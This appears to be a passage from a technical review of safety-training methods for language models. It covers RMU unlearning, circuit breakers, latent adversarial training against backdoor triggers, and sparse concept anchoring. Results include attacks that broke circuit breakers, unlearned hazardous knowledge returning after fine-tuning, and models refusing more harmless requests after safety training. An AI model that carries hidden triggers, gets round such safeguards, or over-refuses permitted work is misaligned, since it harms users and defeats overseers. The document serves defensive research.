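Training against a probe or concept direction can change the readout without changing the model's behaviour, so a falling auxiliary loss is poor evidence of success unless a separate measure of behaviour also improves.

### Freezing the model that the probe reads

A developer can also freeze a copy of the original model together with the probe. The model in training generates an answer, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe scores the copy's hidden states. The copy doesn't change, so the probe goes out of date only if the answers become unlike the text it was fitted on. The deception detector for AI agents described earlier similarly applies its probes to the hidden states of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processes text written by Gemini.

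ProCon uses the original model in a more limited way. It records the original model's projections, or scores, on the training text once, and the penalty compares the current model's scores with them. This takes less computation than running a second model throughout training, but it works only for text that exists before training starts.

A frozen copy has two drawbacks as a basis for an auxiliary loss. Its hidden states depend only on the text, so the probe can't detect anything that the trained model represents but doesn't express in its output. Ordinary gradients also can't flow from the probe's score back to the trained model's hidden states, because the frozen copy receives only finished text. The score can serve as a reward for honest answers, but it can't directly control where the trained model stores the concept.

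## How do safety training methods make sure the rare concept is present?

Most safety training methods keep examples of the rare concept in a separate dataset and draw from it on a schedule, rather than relying on random batches to include them. They also draw ordinary examples, called the retain data, from a second stream. Using the same number of concept examples in every update, such as eight, removes the main source of noise, which is whether a batch contains the concept at all. The choice of denominator then only rescales the concept loss.

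This requires collecting the concept examples in advance. ProCon avoids this because its penalty applies to every ordinary example. Latent adversarial training loosens the requirement by altering hidden states during training until the model shows a behaviour that no example in the batch would trigger.

### Concept whitening

An early method with separate concept batches comes from image recognition. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, wanted individual axes of a hidden layer to stand for concepts such as "airplane" or "bed". Their module first whitens the hidden states: it subtracts their mean and transforms them so that every coordinate has a variance of one and no two coordinates are correlated. It then rotates the result with a matrix Q. Rotation leaves the coordinates uncorrelated, so the training program is free to choose Q to maximise

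sum over concepts j of the average of q_j · ψ(z) over the examples of concept j

where z is a hidden state, ψ is the whitening step and q_j is the axis for concept j.

At every step, the program uses an ordinary batch to update everything in the network except Q. At every 20th step, it also draws one batch for each concept and uses these to update only Q. This interval is close to the running example's average gap of 16 steps between appearances of the concept, but here every example in the batch contains the concept. With a batch of 64, the network would see 64 such examples every 20 steps, compared with about 1.3 under random sampling.

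Chen and colleagues put the module into four pretrained networks and trained each for one more pass through a dataset of scene photographs. The concept examples were objects cut out of images in a different dataset, so the scene photographs needed no concept labels. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original in all four, and in ResNet-18 it fell from 54.5% to 53.9%. To measure how well the module separated seven concepts, they divided the average similarity between images of different concepts by the average similarity between images of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 in one with the module.

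The concept batches hardly disturb the main task because they only rotate the hidden states and never change the features that earlier layers compute. As a result, they can't separate a concept from everything else if those layers don't already do so. When the module was in the second layer, for example, the images that scored highest for "airplane" were mostly white or grey objects on blue backgrounds.

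### RMU

Methods for removing dangerous knowledge let the concept stream change the features themselves. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also introduced a method for removing such knowledge, called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Its loss is

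RMU loss = |h(x_f) − c × u|² + α × |h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)|²

Here x_f is hazardous text, x_r is ordinary "retain" text, h is the hidden state at a chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀ is the same layer's hidden state in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector u is a random unit vector. It is drawn once before training and then stays fixed, as *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* notes. The first term pulls the hidden states of all hazardous text toward the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the hidden states of retain text where they were.

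The constants c and α set the balance between the loss on hazardous text and the loss on ordinary text. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) lists them as 6.5 and 1,200 for the chat model Zephyr-7B. If a hidden state on hazardous text starts near zero, its loss is about 6.5², or 42. On ordinary text, a squared movement of only 0.035 gives the same loss, so even small movements in the retain stream are heavily penalized.

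Li and colleagues first published the method under the name CUT. That version computed its target from prompts about novices and experts instead of using a random vector. Each update used one batch of hazardous text and one of retain text. To remove two subjects, the program alternated between biology and cybersecurity updates, so neither subject was absent for more than one step. It computed the loss at a single layer and changed only that layer and the two before it, which kept the compute low enough to use the method on a model with 34 billion parameters.

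The model card *Zephyr RMU* gives the results for the version with a random vector. The first three columns are multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score 25%, and MT-Bench rates conversation.

| Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |

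The average score on general knowledge doesn't show some of the damage. With CUT, the model kept most of its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to what the method removed. The retain stream consisted of Wikipedia articles, which did little to protect those subjects. Li and colleagues had also collected retain texts about biology and computing, but the method worked better with unrelated text because related text retaught the model what it was supposed to forget.

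*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) explains why RMU works. Once every hazardous text produces almost the same hidden state, later layers can't distinguish the texts. The model becomes less confident about each next token and writes wrong or nonsensical answers. The paper also reports that the loss fails to converge when the hidden states are longer than c, which makes RMU less effective in middle and later layers. Adaptive RMU addresses this by adjusting c to the length of the hidden states, and it works at most layers without extra computation.

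### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, dropped the random target. In circuit breaking, any position at right angles to the original hidden state will do. Each update draws harmful text x_s and retain text x_r and computes

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of h(x_s) and h₀(x_s))

retain loss = |h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)|

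total loss = α × (1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α × (t/2T) × retain loss

where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the start, almost all the weight is on rerouting. Halfway through, rerouting has three times the weight of the retain loss, and by the last step the two are equal. The method therefore disrupts the harmful hidden states first and gives more and more weight to protecting ordinary behaviour.

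The rerouting loss has no gradient once the similarity reaches zero. Late in training, a batch full of harmful text may therefore contribute nothing to the update, as an empty batch would, because the method has already succeeded on that text.

Zou and colleagues tried other targets. RMU's loss, which uses a constant random vector as its target, failed to converge in their setting. Drawing a new random vector at each step worked if all its entries were positive, but not if they were centred on zero. The cosine loss was the most stable, and it has no target length to tune.

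A batch can contain harmful requests without the harmful concept being present in the hidden states, because a model that already refuses such requests may represent little more than the coming refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed many of the requests from the concept stream and kept the harmful answers, which evoke the hidden states that arise after refusal has failed. For Llama 3 8B, they also added refusals to the retain stream so that the model would still refuse in its normal way.

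They tested the models with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1 for both models.

A probe trained on the same two streams came fairly close to the circuit-breaker models' performance without changing the model. It checked every token of an answer and replaced the answer with a refusal if any token looked harmful. The table shows attack success over five of the tests. The probes' thresholds were set so that they flagged about as many harmless requests as the circuit-breaker models refused.

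| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Probe with a small neural network | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

None of these attacks was designed to evade the probe, so the comparison may make the probe look better than it is. The original results for circuit breakers were also too optimistic. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to one type of attack, which alters the model's input vectors directly, and raised its success rate to 100%. Ordinary users can't alter input vectors, but the result means that the model could still produce the harmful behaviour.

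### How latent adversarial training works

A concept stream can only cover failures that someone has thought of. Ordinary adversarial training has the same limitation, because it trains a model on inputs that developers have found to cause failures. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) attack the model's hidden states instead of its inputs.

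Split the model into f, the layers up to a chosen point, and g, the layers after it. Ordinary training minimises the loss L(g(f(x)), y) for an input x and a desired output y. Latent adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σ_i [ max over δ_i of L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i) ], with |δ_i| ≤ ε

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, and δ_i is a perturbation, a vector added to the hidden state of example i. The inner part searches for the perturbation that does the most damage, and the outer part trains the model to give the desired output anyway. Without the limit ε, the perturbation could turn the hidden state into any vector, and the model would have no way to recover the right answer.

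One update has three steps:

1. The program runs the batch through f to get the hidden states.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for δ, moves δ in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks it back to length ε if it has become longer. It repeats this several times.
3. It holds δ fixed and updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed hidden states.

The program then discards δ and starts again with the next batch.

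An invented example shows how this can produce a behaviour that the batch doesn't contain. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = 3h₁ + 4h₂ and h₁ and h₂ are two numbers in the hidden state. h₂ is 0 on all the training data and becomes negative only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. A harmful request without the trigger has the hidden state (1, 0), so s is 3 and the model refuses 95% of the time.

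Ordinary training can't remove the trigger's effect. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the number the weight multiplies. The weight of 4 multiplies h₂, which is always 0, so it never changes.

Now let ε be 1. The most damaging perturbation points directly against the weights, so δ = (−0.6, −0.8). The hidden state becomes (0.4, −0.8), s falls to −2, and the model refuses only 12% of the time. The model now fails much as it would with a trigger, even though the batch contained none. The loss rises from 0.05 to 2.13, and a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights from 3 and 4 to about 3.18 and 3.65. An ordinary step would have changed them to 3.02 and 4. Further updates keep shrinking the weight the trigger depends on.

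In a real model, the search finds a trigger's effect only if that effect lies within ε of an ordinary hidden state and in a direction that raises the loss. The search may also find hidden states that no real input can produce, and the model then learns to resist something that would never happen. The argument for the method is that middle layers represent more abstract features than the input does. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that perturbing those features may cause failures that have no explicit example in the training data.

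### Untargeted attacks

Casper and colleagues use an untargeted search, which looks for any way to make the output wrong. It needs only ordinary inputs and their correct outputs, so it can run even when the concept's prevalence is zero.

They tested it on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model give a chosen wrong output. They first trained the trojans into each model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with no triggers. This is one of the closest available tests of whether training can change a behaviour that is absent from every batch. They compared fine-tuning with latent attacks, with attacks on the input (for text, on the vectors that represent the tokens), and with random perturbations of the hidden states.

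In an image network, latent attacks gave a better trade-off between accuracy on clean images and resistance to trojans than input attacks did. The improvement was 68% larger when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the image, but only 1.5% larger when it was a natural feature of the scene. In a text classifier that detected descriptions of injuries, the advantage on trojans was about 1%.

The results for Llama 2 7B were mixed. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, including eight trojans, and then on 10,000 desirable examples alone. Latent attacks removed the trojans better than input attacks when the data came from one source, but worse when it came from another, even though the trojans were the same. In some runs, all three kinds of fine-tuning made the trojans more entrenched. The method was also sensitive to the choice of layer, and there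 was no principled way to choose ε.

The advantage was very small for the natural feature, which models a concept such as deception better than a pasted patch does. The evidence that untargeted attacks can replace missing concept examples is therefore weak.

### Targeted attacks

Sheshadri and colleagues aim the search at a particular bad behaviour. Their main version needs harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The search chooses δ to minimise

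attack loss = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

and the model then trains to minimise

defence loss = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

Both losses use the perturbed hidden states. The attack makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely, and the defence does the reverse. A second stream of ordinary, unperturbed conversations preserves the model's normal behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt tokens, at four layers spread through the model, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer.

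The method therefore also depends on a concept stream. It needs examples of the harmful behaviour, but it doesn't need examples of every way to trigger it.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. Attack success is averaged over six kinds of test. Computation is measured relative to refusal training, which uses the same paired answers without perturbations.

| Training | Attack success | MMLU | Computation |
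|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 63.8% | – |
| Refusal training | 6.0% | 63.9% | 1 |
| Refusal training with perturbations | 1.8% | 61.3% | 9 |

The last row includes perturbations of both the input vectors and the hidden states. No run on this model used the input perturbations alone, so the table can't show how much the latent attacks contributed. The latent attacks took much less computation than searching for attacks in text. On Llama 2, a rival method that searches in text took 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training.

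An untargeted version did about as well or slightly worse on most of the tests, but much worse on two of them. It reduced general performance less.

Targeting made a clear difference for hidden triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword. They fine-tuned each model for 1,024 steps with batches of 16, using pairs of harmless and harmful answers but no keywords. A separate model then scored the models' answers to prompts containing the keyword, giving safer answers higher scores. The table covers four of the five models.

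| Model | Before | Ordinary preference training | With latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

Without the keyword, the models scored roughly 3 to 4 after training. Latent attacks therefore removed most of the trigger's effect in three of these models and part of it in model C. In the fifth model, ordinary training strengthened the trigger, while latent attacks weakened it. General knowledge scores usually fell by less than a percentage point.

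These results are much more consistent than those from the untargeted attacks on Llama 2, probably because the search had a description of the bad behaviour. Every training pair contained a harmful answer, and only the keyword was missing. The experiment shows that a model can unlearn its response to an unknown trigger, but not that it can unlearn a behaviour that is absent from the training data.

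Latent attacks can also strengthen RMU. The attack searches for a perturbation that makes the model predict hazardous text well again, and RMU then has to push the perturbed hidden state to the random target. In Zephyr-7B, adding the attack lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 28.4% to 24.4%, which is about chance, and reduced its MMLU score by 1.2 points. Latent attacks also strengthened a method that makes a model forget the Harry Potter books. That training covered only 100 batches of 16 passages, with four updates on each. When the researchers asked about the books in Spanish, the model's familiarity score was 0.68 originally, 0.038 after ordinary unlearning and 0.012 with latent attacks.

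### Narrow concept data and over-refusal

A concept stream teaches the model what its examples have in common, which may be narrower than the concept the developer has in mind. Zou and colleagues split their harmful data into six categories and trained a separate circuit-breaker model on each. Protection was strong within the training category, but in other categories it depended on how similar they were to that one. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against more kinds of harm than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

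The data can also affect more than the target concept. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and similar methods for perturbing hidden states regardless of which features they disturb. Where hazardous and ordinary knowledge share features, these methods damage both, which fits the loss of introductory virology described above. A retain stream can protect the shared features only if it contains text that uses them.

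Over-refusal is a related problem. With circuit breakers, the share of ordinary user requests that the model refused rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Llama 3's increase of four percentage points matters when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the model refuses about 40 more harmless requests for every harmful one it receives. Two-stream training makes this easy to overlook, because harmful text is far more common in training than it will be in use.

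The retain stream again gives some control. When Zou and colleagues removed the added refusals from it, the model resisted attacks better but lost some general ability.

### Later fine-tuning

The concept stream usually stops when safety training ends, and later training can then undo the effects of safety training. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by training unlearned models on two passages of hazardous text for up to 20 steps. Accuracy on hazardous questions rose by an average of 15.7 percentage points. The two passages could have covered very little of the subject, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the models.

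The table shows accuracy on hazardous questions after this retraining.

| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| RMU, then retrained | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with latent attacks, then retrained | 43.0% | 31.0% |

Latent attacks slow recovery during retraining but don't come close to preventing it. Across two unlearning methods and both subjects, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without latent attacks and 59.9% with them.

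Further training on harmless data can also undo safety training, as Cao and colleagues found with general instructions. A developer who expects further training can mix concept examples into it or limit how far it moves the hidden states. The developer can also use gradient routing during the original training to keep dangerous knowledge in a part of the network that can be removed.

### Is clean erasure possible?

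Poor data may not be the only cause of these methods' side effects. Yang, Chen and colleagues argue in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (2025) that it is generally impossible to erase a harmful concept from hidden states without damaging useful information. Their July 2026 revision keeps this conclusion.

They start from a case where erasure works. Suppose a method changes each hidden state h to Ph + b, where P is a matrix and b is a vector. An earlier theorem states that linear probes can no longer detect the concept if and only if

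P × Cov(h, Z) = 0

where Z marks whether the concept is present and Cov is the covariance between h and Z. For a single concept, this covariance points along the difference between the average hidden states with and without the concept. Removing that one direction makes the two averages equal, and the rest of the hidden state can stay as it was.

A non-linear probe can detect a concept even when its average hidden state is the same as that of ordinary text. For example, a hidden state might be a single number that is −1 for cooking, +1 for chess and 0 for harmful requests. If cooking and chess are equally common, the average for ordinary text is also 0, so linear erasure has nothing to remove. A non-linear probe can still identify every harmful request by checking whether the number is near 0. To hide harmful requests completely, a fixed rule would have to give all three subjects the same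 number, so the model could no longer tell cooking from chess.

Yang and colleagues state a theorem that any rule that makes hidden states independent of the concept distorts them more than replacing them all with their average would, unless the rule is itself constant. As stated in 2025, the theorem is too strong, because it assumes only that the hidden states carry some information about the concept. For example, suppose a hidden state has one number for the subject and an unrelated number for harmfulness. Setting the second number to its average erases harmfulness completely and leaves the subject intact.

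The argument therefore holds only if harmful and useful information are also entangled, as in the cooking and chess example. Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that they are. In plots of real hidden states, the boundary between harmless prompts and prompts designed to bypass safety training was curved. It is still unknown how much useful information must be lost to erasure in practice.

RMU and circuit breakers aren't designed for erasure in this strict sense. RMU sends all hazardous text to one unusual point, which should make it easier to recognise as hazardous. The model instead loses the ability to tell one hazardous text from another. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but such methods have other drawbacks. Yang and colleagues note that prompts designed to bypass safety training can make circuit-breaker models produce random, repeated tokens instead of a sensible refusal.

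Their remedy, concept concentration, changes the training data to make harmfulness easier to separate. GPT-4o rewrites the answers in the safety data to follow a fixed sequence: reason about the request, name the concepts involved, check whether any are unsafe, and then refuse or answer. To get the sequence right, the model being trained has to determine whether the request is harmful before it responds. In a simplified model with one output for the concept and another for the response, Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of training gathers the linear information about harmfulness into a single direction. Standard methods can then remove or modify that direction with less damage. Real language models don't have two separate outputs, so the proof only suggests why the method might work.

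According to *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, the conference version of the paper, the rewritten data made several existing methods much more resistant to familiar and unfamiliar attacks, and the models stayed strong at mathematics and programming. The 2025 version tested four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Concept concentration also makes each concept example more informative. A plain refusal looks much the same whatever the request, whereas the rewritten answer names the concept, so the ordinary next-token loss trains the model to identify it. But the method doesn't make the concept appear more often, so a developer still needs a separate concept stream to avoid batches with no concept examples.

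## Can a few scattered labels fix where a model stores a concept?

A separate concept stream guarantees that the concept appears on schedule. Fraser and Wielopolski tested training without one. They trained small networks to reproduce colours, using ordinary random batches in which fewer than one example in a thousand was labelled "red". About 95% of the batches had no labelled example, yet the networks usually represented red along the direction the researchers had chosen in advance. Fraser later got a similar result in a small transformer. These are the closest available experiments to the problem of empty batches, but none varied the batch size or the spacing of the labels.

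### The loss terms in Sparse Concept Anchoring

The colour networks are autoencoders, which pass their input through a narrow middle layer and are trained to reproduce it. The input is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. The middle layer has four or five numbers, which the network rescales to a vector z of length one. The main loss is the squared difference between the input and output colours.

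Before training, the developer picks a direction v for the concept, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for red. Only chosen concepts get a target, whereas preset class targets in contrastive learning cover every class. The network is free to arrange everything else. The full method, called Sparse Concept Anchoring, has five possible loss terms:

| Term | Loss | Examples it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − z·v | Labelled concept examples |
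| Subspace | Sum of squares of the coordinates outside the concept's own | Labelled concept examples |
| Separation | Average of (z_i·z_j)^100 over pairs in the batch | All |
| Repulsion from a direction | max(0, z·v) | All |
| Repulsion from a subspace | Sum of squares of the coordinates inside it | All |

The subspace term suits a concept that needs more than one direction. Fraser and Wielopolski used it in some runs to confine vivid colours to two dimensions, where they formed a colour wheel.

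The separation term keeps the network from giving many colours nearly the same vector. Because of the large exponent, it affects only very close pairs. A pair with a similarity of 0.99 adds 0.37 to the sum, a pair at 0.95 adds 0.006, and a pair at 0.9 adds almost nothing. The term is a plain average over pairs, so its expected value, unlike that of InfoNCE, is the same at any batch size, and a larger batch only makes it less noisy.

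The simplest runs used only the anchor and separation terms. Runs meant to delete red permanently added two kinds of repulsion, one pushing every colour off the red axis and the other pushing every colour away from the direction opposite to red.

### 83 labels in 1,501 batches

Each run drew 96,064 colours at random from a grid of 512, in 1,501 batches of 64. The program also assigned the labels at random, to imitate careless labelling of real data. The probability that a colour got the label "red" was

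0.08 × [r × (1 − g/2 − b/2)]^8

where r, g and b are its amounts of red, green and blue. Pure red therefore got the label 8% of the time, and an orange with g = 0.5 got it 0.8% of the time. The same colour could have the label in one batch and lack it in the next.

An average run had about 83 labels. The formula implies that only about 15 of them would have fallen on pure red and the rest on similar colours. Pure red came up about 188 times per run, so it appeared without a label more than 170 times.

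With 83 labels among 96,064 examples, the prevalence is 0.00086, and the empty-batch formula gives 94.6% of batches without a label. About 81 batches in the whole run had at least one, or one about every 19 steps on average. The concept was slightly rarer than in the running example.

In an earlier notebook, *Experiment 1.8*, the project's code averages such a loss by multiplying each anchor loss by the strength of its label, adding up the results, and dividing by the total strength of the labels in the batch. If labels are 0 or 1, this means dividing by the number of concept examples, K. The code skips the term when a batch has no labels. A lone example gets the full weight even if its label is weak, because the strength cancels, so it has the same loss with a label of 0.1 as with a label of 1. The published runs used later code, which may differ. If it averages in the same way, an anchor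 weight of 0.1 amounts to about 0.005 when spread over all steps.

The optimiser settings were favourable for a rare concept. The runs used Adam with β₂ = 0.999, so its running average of squared gradients covered about 54 labelled batches. They did not use weight decay, which could have eroded the concept's position between labels.

### Suppressing and deleting red

Fraser and Wielopolski tested whether the model stored red along v, the direction they had chosen for it, by suppressing that direction and measuring the error in each colour. While the network runs, suppression subtracts the part of the middle layer's vector z that points toward v, as DeepRefusal does with the refusal direction, but only if z and v are less than 90 degrees apart. The subtracted part has length cos θ, where θ is the angle between z and v. If the decoder, which turns z back into a colour, is roughly linear, the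 squared error from suppression should be proportional to cos²θ. A colour at 60 degrees from v should then have a quarter of pure red's error, and a colour at 90 degrees should have none.

Weight ablation permanently sets to zero all the weights that write to or read from the red coordinate. The network then rescales what remains to length one, so the vector for red points in an unplanned direction.

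For scale, replacing pure red with mid-grey gives an error of 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour gives 0.33 on average. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks with different random seeds for each experiment. They measured selectivity as the R² between the error for each colour and a power of its similarity to red, where 1 is a perfect fit. For suppression they squared the similarity, because a squared relationship follows from the geometry. For ablation they cubed it, because they observed a cubic relationship, though they could only suggest a reason for it.

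| Network and intervention | Selectivity over 60 runs (mean ± standard deviation) | Selected run | Added error for red | Added error for cyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and vivid colours anchored, suppression | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Only red anchored, suppression | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Red anchored with repulsion, ablation | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The second row comes from the notebook *Experiment 2.5.1*, where selectivity ranged from 0.85 to 0.98. The third comes from *Experiment 2.9.1*, where it ranged from 0.06 to 0.98. Suppression therefore worked in every run with a single anchor, but ablation failed badly in at least one run.

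Ablation also needed the repulsion terms. Without them, it damaged cyan as badly as red, with added errors of 0.34 and 0.33 in the first network. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had placed it at the other end of the same axis. Suppression doesn't affect the cyan end because it subtracts only positive components, but ablation zeroes the coordinate and so removes both ends. Repulsion wasn't enough by itself, though. According to *Experiment 2.9*, an earlier attempt with repulsion in four dimensions removed far more than red, perhaps because the network had too little room to satisfy all the terms. Adding a fifth dimension and extra layers provided that room.

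Later work suggests that the deletion step, rather than unlucky timing of the labels, caused the spread in the ablation results. In *concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, a series of progress reports to the research-funding platform Manifund, Fraser says that choosing in advance where deleted colours should go solved the problem. The number of labels doesn't seem to have been decisive either, since the best ablation run had 75, fewer than the average of 84.

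The results for individual colours in the table come from selected networks. Fraser and Wielopolski first kept the runs that no other run beat on all their measures at once, which left 22 candidates in the ablation experiment and 4 in the main suppression experiment. They then chose the most selective of these. This selection requires knowing how red every test colour is, far more information than the 83 training labels contain. A developer working on deception would need a similarly well-labelled test set to pick out the good runs.

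### Loss weights that change during training

Fraser and Wielopolski found no good configuration with fixed loss weights, so they varied the weights during training and tuned the schedules by hand while watching how the colours moved. In the runs with only red anchored, the anchor weight peaked at 0.1 halfway through and fell to zero by step 1,425. In the ablation runs, the weight on repulsion from the red axis began at 0.25 to clear the axis, and had dropped to 0.003 by step 750 so that the anchor could pull red onto it.

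*Side quests in curriculum learning and regularization* describes an earlier attempt to do this in stages. Training began with only the primary and secondary colours. Once their positions had settled, an anchor penalised any drift, and training gradually added the other colours. About a quarter of the runs ended with the colours out of order. New colours also had to be added with a low weight or learning rate to avoid disrupting what the network had learned.

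The published schedules contain an accidental test of a long gap. All the concept terms were off for the last 75 steps, about four times the average gap between labelled batches, while the learning rate was still between 0.05 and 0.1. The selectivity results were measured after this stretch, so red can't have moved far from its anchor in most runs. But by then the networks already reproduced colours almost perfectly, so the main loss was making only small changes. An equally long gap early in training could be much more harmful.

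### Red in a transformer

Fraser next trained transformers on equations such as "red + blue = purple", with 216 colours. Each hidden state was a vector of 64 numbers, again rescaled to length one. The models learned to predict the colour on the right, even for pairs they had never seen.

The labels were less precise than in the autoencoders. Each applied to a whole equation and didn't identify which token was red. An equation containing pure red got the label 8% of the time, and one containing a similar colour sometimes got it too. Pure red accounted for 31% of the labelled equations and the ten reddest colours for 85%. About 0.12% of all equations had a label. At that rate, about 93% of batches of 64 would contain no labelled equations.

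With only the anchor term, red moved to the chosen direction, but all the other colours moved toward it too. Adding repulsion from the red axis restored the separation. In every version, the share of equations the model completed correctly stayed within 0.02 of the share without anchoring.

The anchor term also made tokens unrelated to red point in the red direction, because it averaged the pull over every token in a labelled equation, including the plus sign, the equals sign and the other colour. Fraser found that restricting the pull to the first colour in the equation worked better than repulsion, and that combining the two helped somewhat more. In ordinary text, however, nobody knows which token carries the concept.

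The solution was to replace the average with a soft minimum. If d_i is the anchor loss at position i, then

soft minimum = −(1/ω) × log(average of exp(−ω × d_i))

where a larger ω focuses the loss more sharply on the smallest d_i. Suppose that one of five tokens has an anchor loss of 0.2 and the others have a loss of 1. With ω = 5, the first token gets 93% of the pull. With ω = 1 it gets 36%, and with a plain average 20%. The token already closest to the anchor therefore gets the strongest pull.

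This could in principle lock in an early mistake, since a plus sign that happened to start near the anchor would be pulled closer. But plus signs also appear in all the unlabelled equations, where repulsion pushes them away. Red is what the labelled equations have in common, so over many batches red should end up near the anchor. This happened in the experiments without help, even when either side of the plus sign could trigger the label. The Manifund updates add that only the softest version kept the alignment properly graded in every run, with less red colours less aligned.

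Fraser then tested which parts of the recipe were necessary. A constant anchor weight worked as well as a schedule, and half as many passes through the data were enough. The repulsion schedule was necessary, because the grading disappeared when a constant weight delivered the same total repulsion.

These experiments show that sparse labels can place a concept in a transformer without harming performance on its main task. At the time of the update, Fraser had not tested whether suppressing the red direction stops the model from completing equations that involve red. If the model also stores red elsewhere, suppression could fail even though the anchored direction looks correct.

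### Why colour is an easy case

The colour experiments are favourable to sparse labels in several ways. The simplest autoencoder has only 263 parameters, and it sees each of its 512 colours about 188 times. A labelled red and an unlabelled red are the same input, so moving the representation of one also moves the other. Two deceptive passages, however, may share hardly any words, and a label on one helps with the other only if the model already represents them similarly.

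Similar colours have similar numerical values, so a smooth network tends to place them together without any labels. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* reports that anchoring red alone made related colours cluster nearby. For language, Fraser and Wielopolski expect that similarity will depend on context and that labels will be more subjective. They suggest labelling whole passages, either based on their source or with an automatic classifier, and applying a weak pull to every token.

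The position of red may also have unusually little effect on the main loss. If the middle layer's vectors all rotate together, the decoder can undo the rotation with its first set of weights and produce exactly the same colours. The anchor therefore only has to tip training towards one of many equally good solutions. Fraser and Wielopolski report that in their main suppression runs, the anchor rotated the whole colour wheel until red lined up with its target. A few labels are enough for that because each one moves all the colours at once. Such a rotation would also explain why the other colours followed red in the transformer.

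For the same reason, the main loss does little to push red away from its anchor in batches without labels. In the simple model of drift described earlier, this is the random case, where errors grow slowly with the length of the gap between labels. A concept that the main loss pushes steadily in another direction would need more frequent labels. Anchoring a concept to a single axis and keeping everything else off that axis is also a stronger requirement than rotation, and the colour networks needed schedules and extra dimensions to meet it.

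### What repulsion does between labels

Repulsion acts on every example, so it is active even in empty batches. It can keep other colours off the axis, so that the next label only has to correct the position of red. It probably doesn't hold red itself in place, because it pushes unlabelled reds off the axis too. These are inferences from the loss terms and the final results, since neither project tracked the position of red between labels.

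A small calculation shows how the two forces could balance. Let x be a colour's coordinate on the red axis, and let q be the share of its appearances that have the label. Suppose that the program divides the anchor loss by K, which is nearly always 1, and the repulsion loss by the batch size of 64. If λ_a and λ_r are the two weights, the average loss per appearance is

q × λ_a × (1 − x) + λ_r × x²/64

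which is lowest at

x = 32 × q × λ_a/λ_r

or at 1 if that is larger than 1. With λ_r set to 2.5 times λ_a, pure red (q = 0.08) settles at 1, the orange described above (q = 0.008) at 0.1, and colours that never get the label at 0. Repulsion thus turns the frequency of the labels into a graded position. Without it, even a colour that rarely got the label would eventually move all the way to the anchor, unless the other losses stopped it.

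If λ_r is ten times λ_a, pure red only reaches 0.26. Too much repulsion in the empty batches therefore pushes away the concept it is meant to protect. This may be why a strong early push followed by a weak one worked better than a constant weight. The balance also depends on the batch size, because the factor of 32 is half the batch size of 64. Doubling the batch size would halve the repulsion on each example but leave the pull on a lone labelled example unchanged. A developer who changed the batch size would have to retune λ_r or use the same denominator for both terms.

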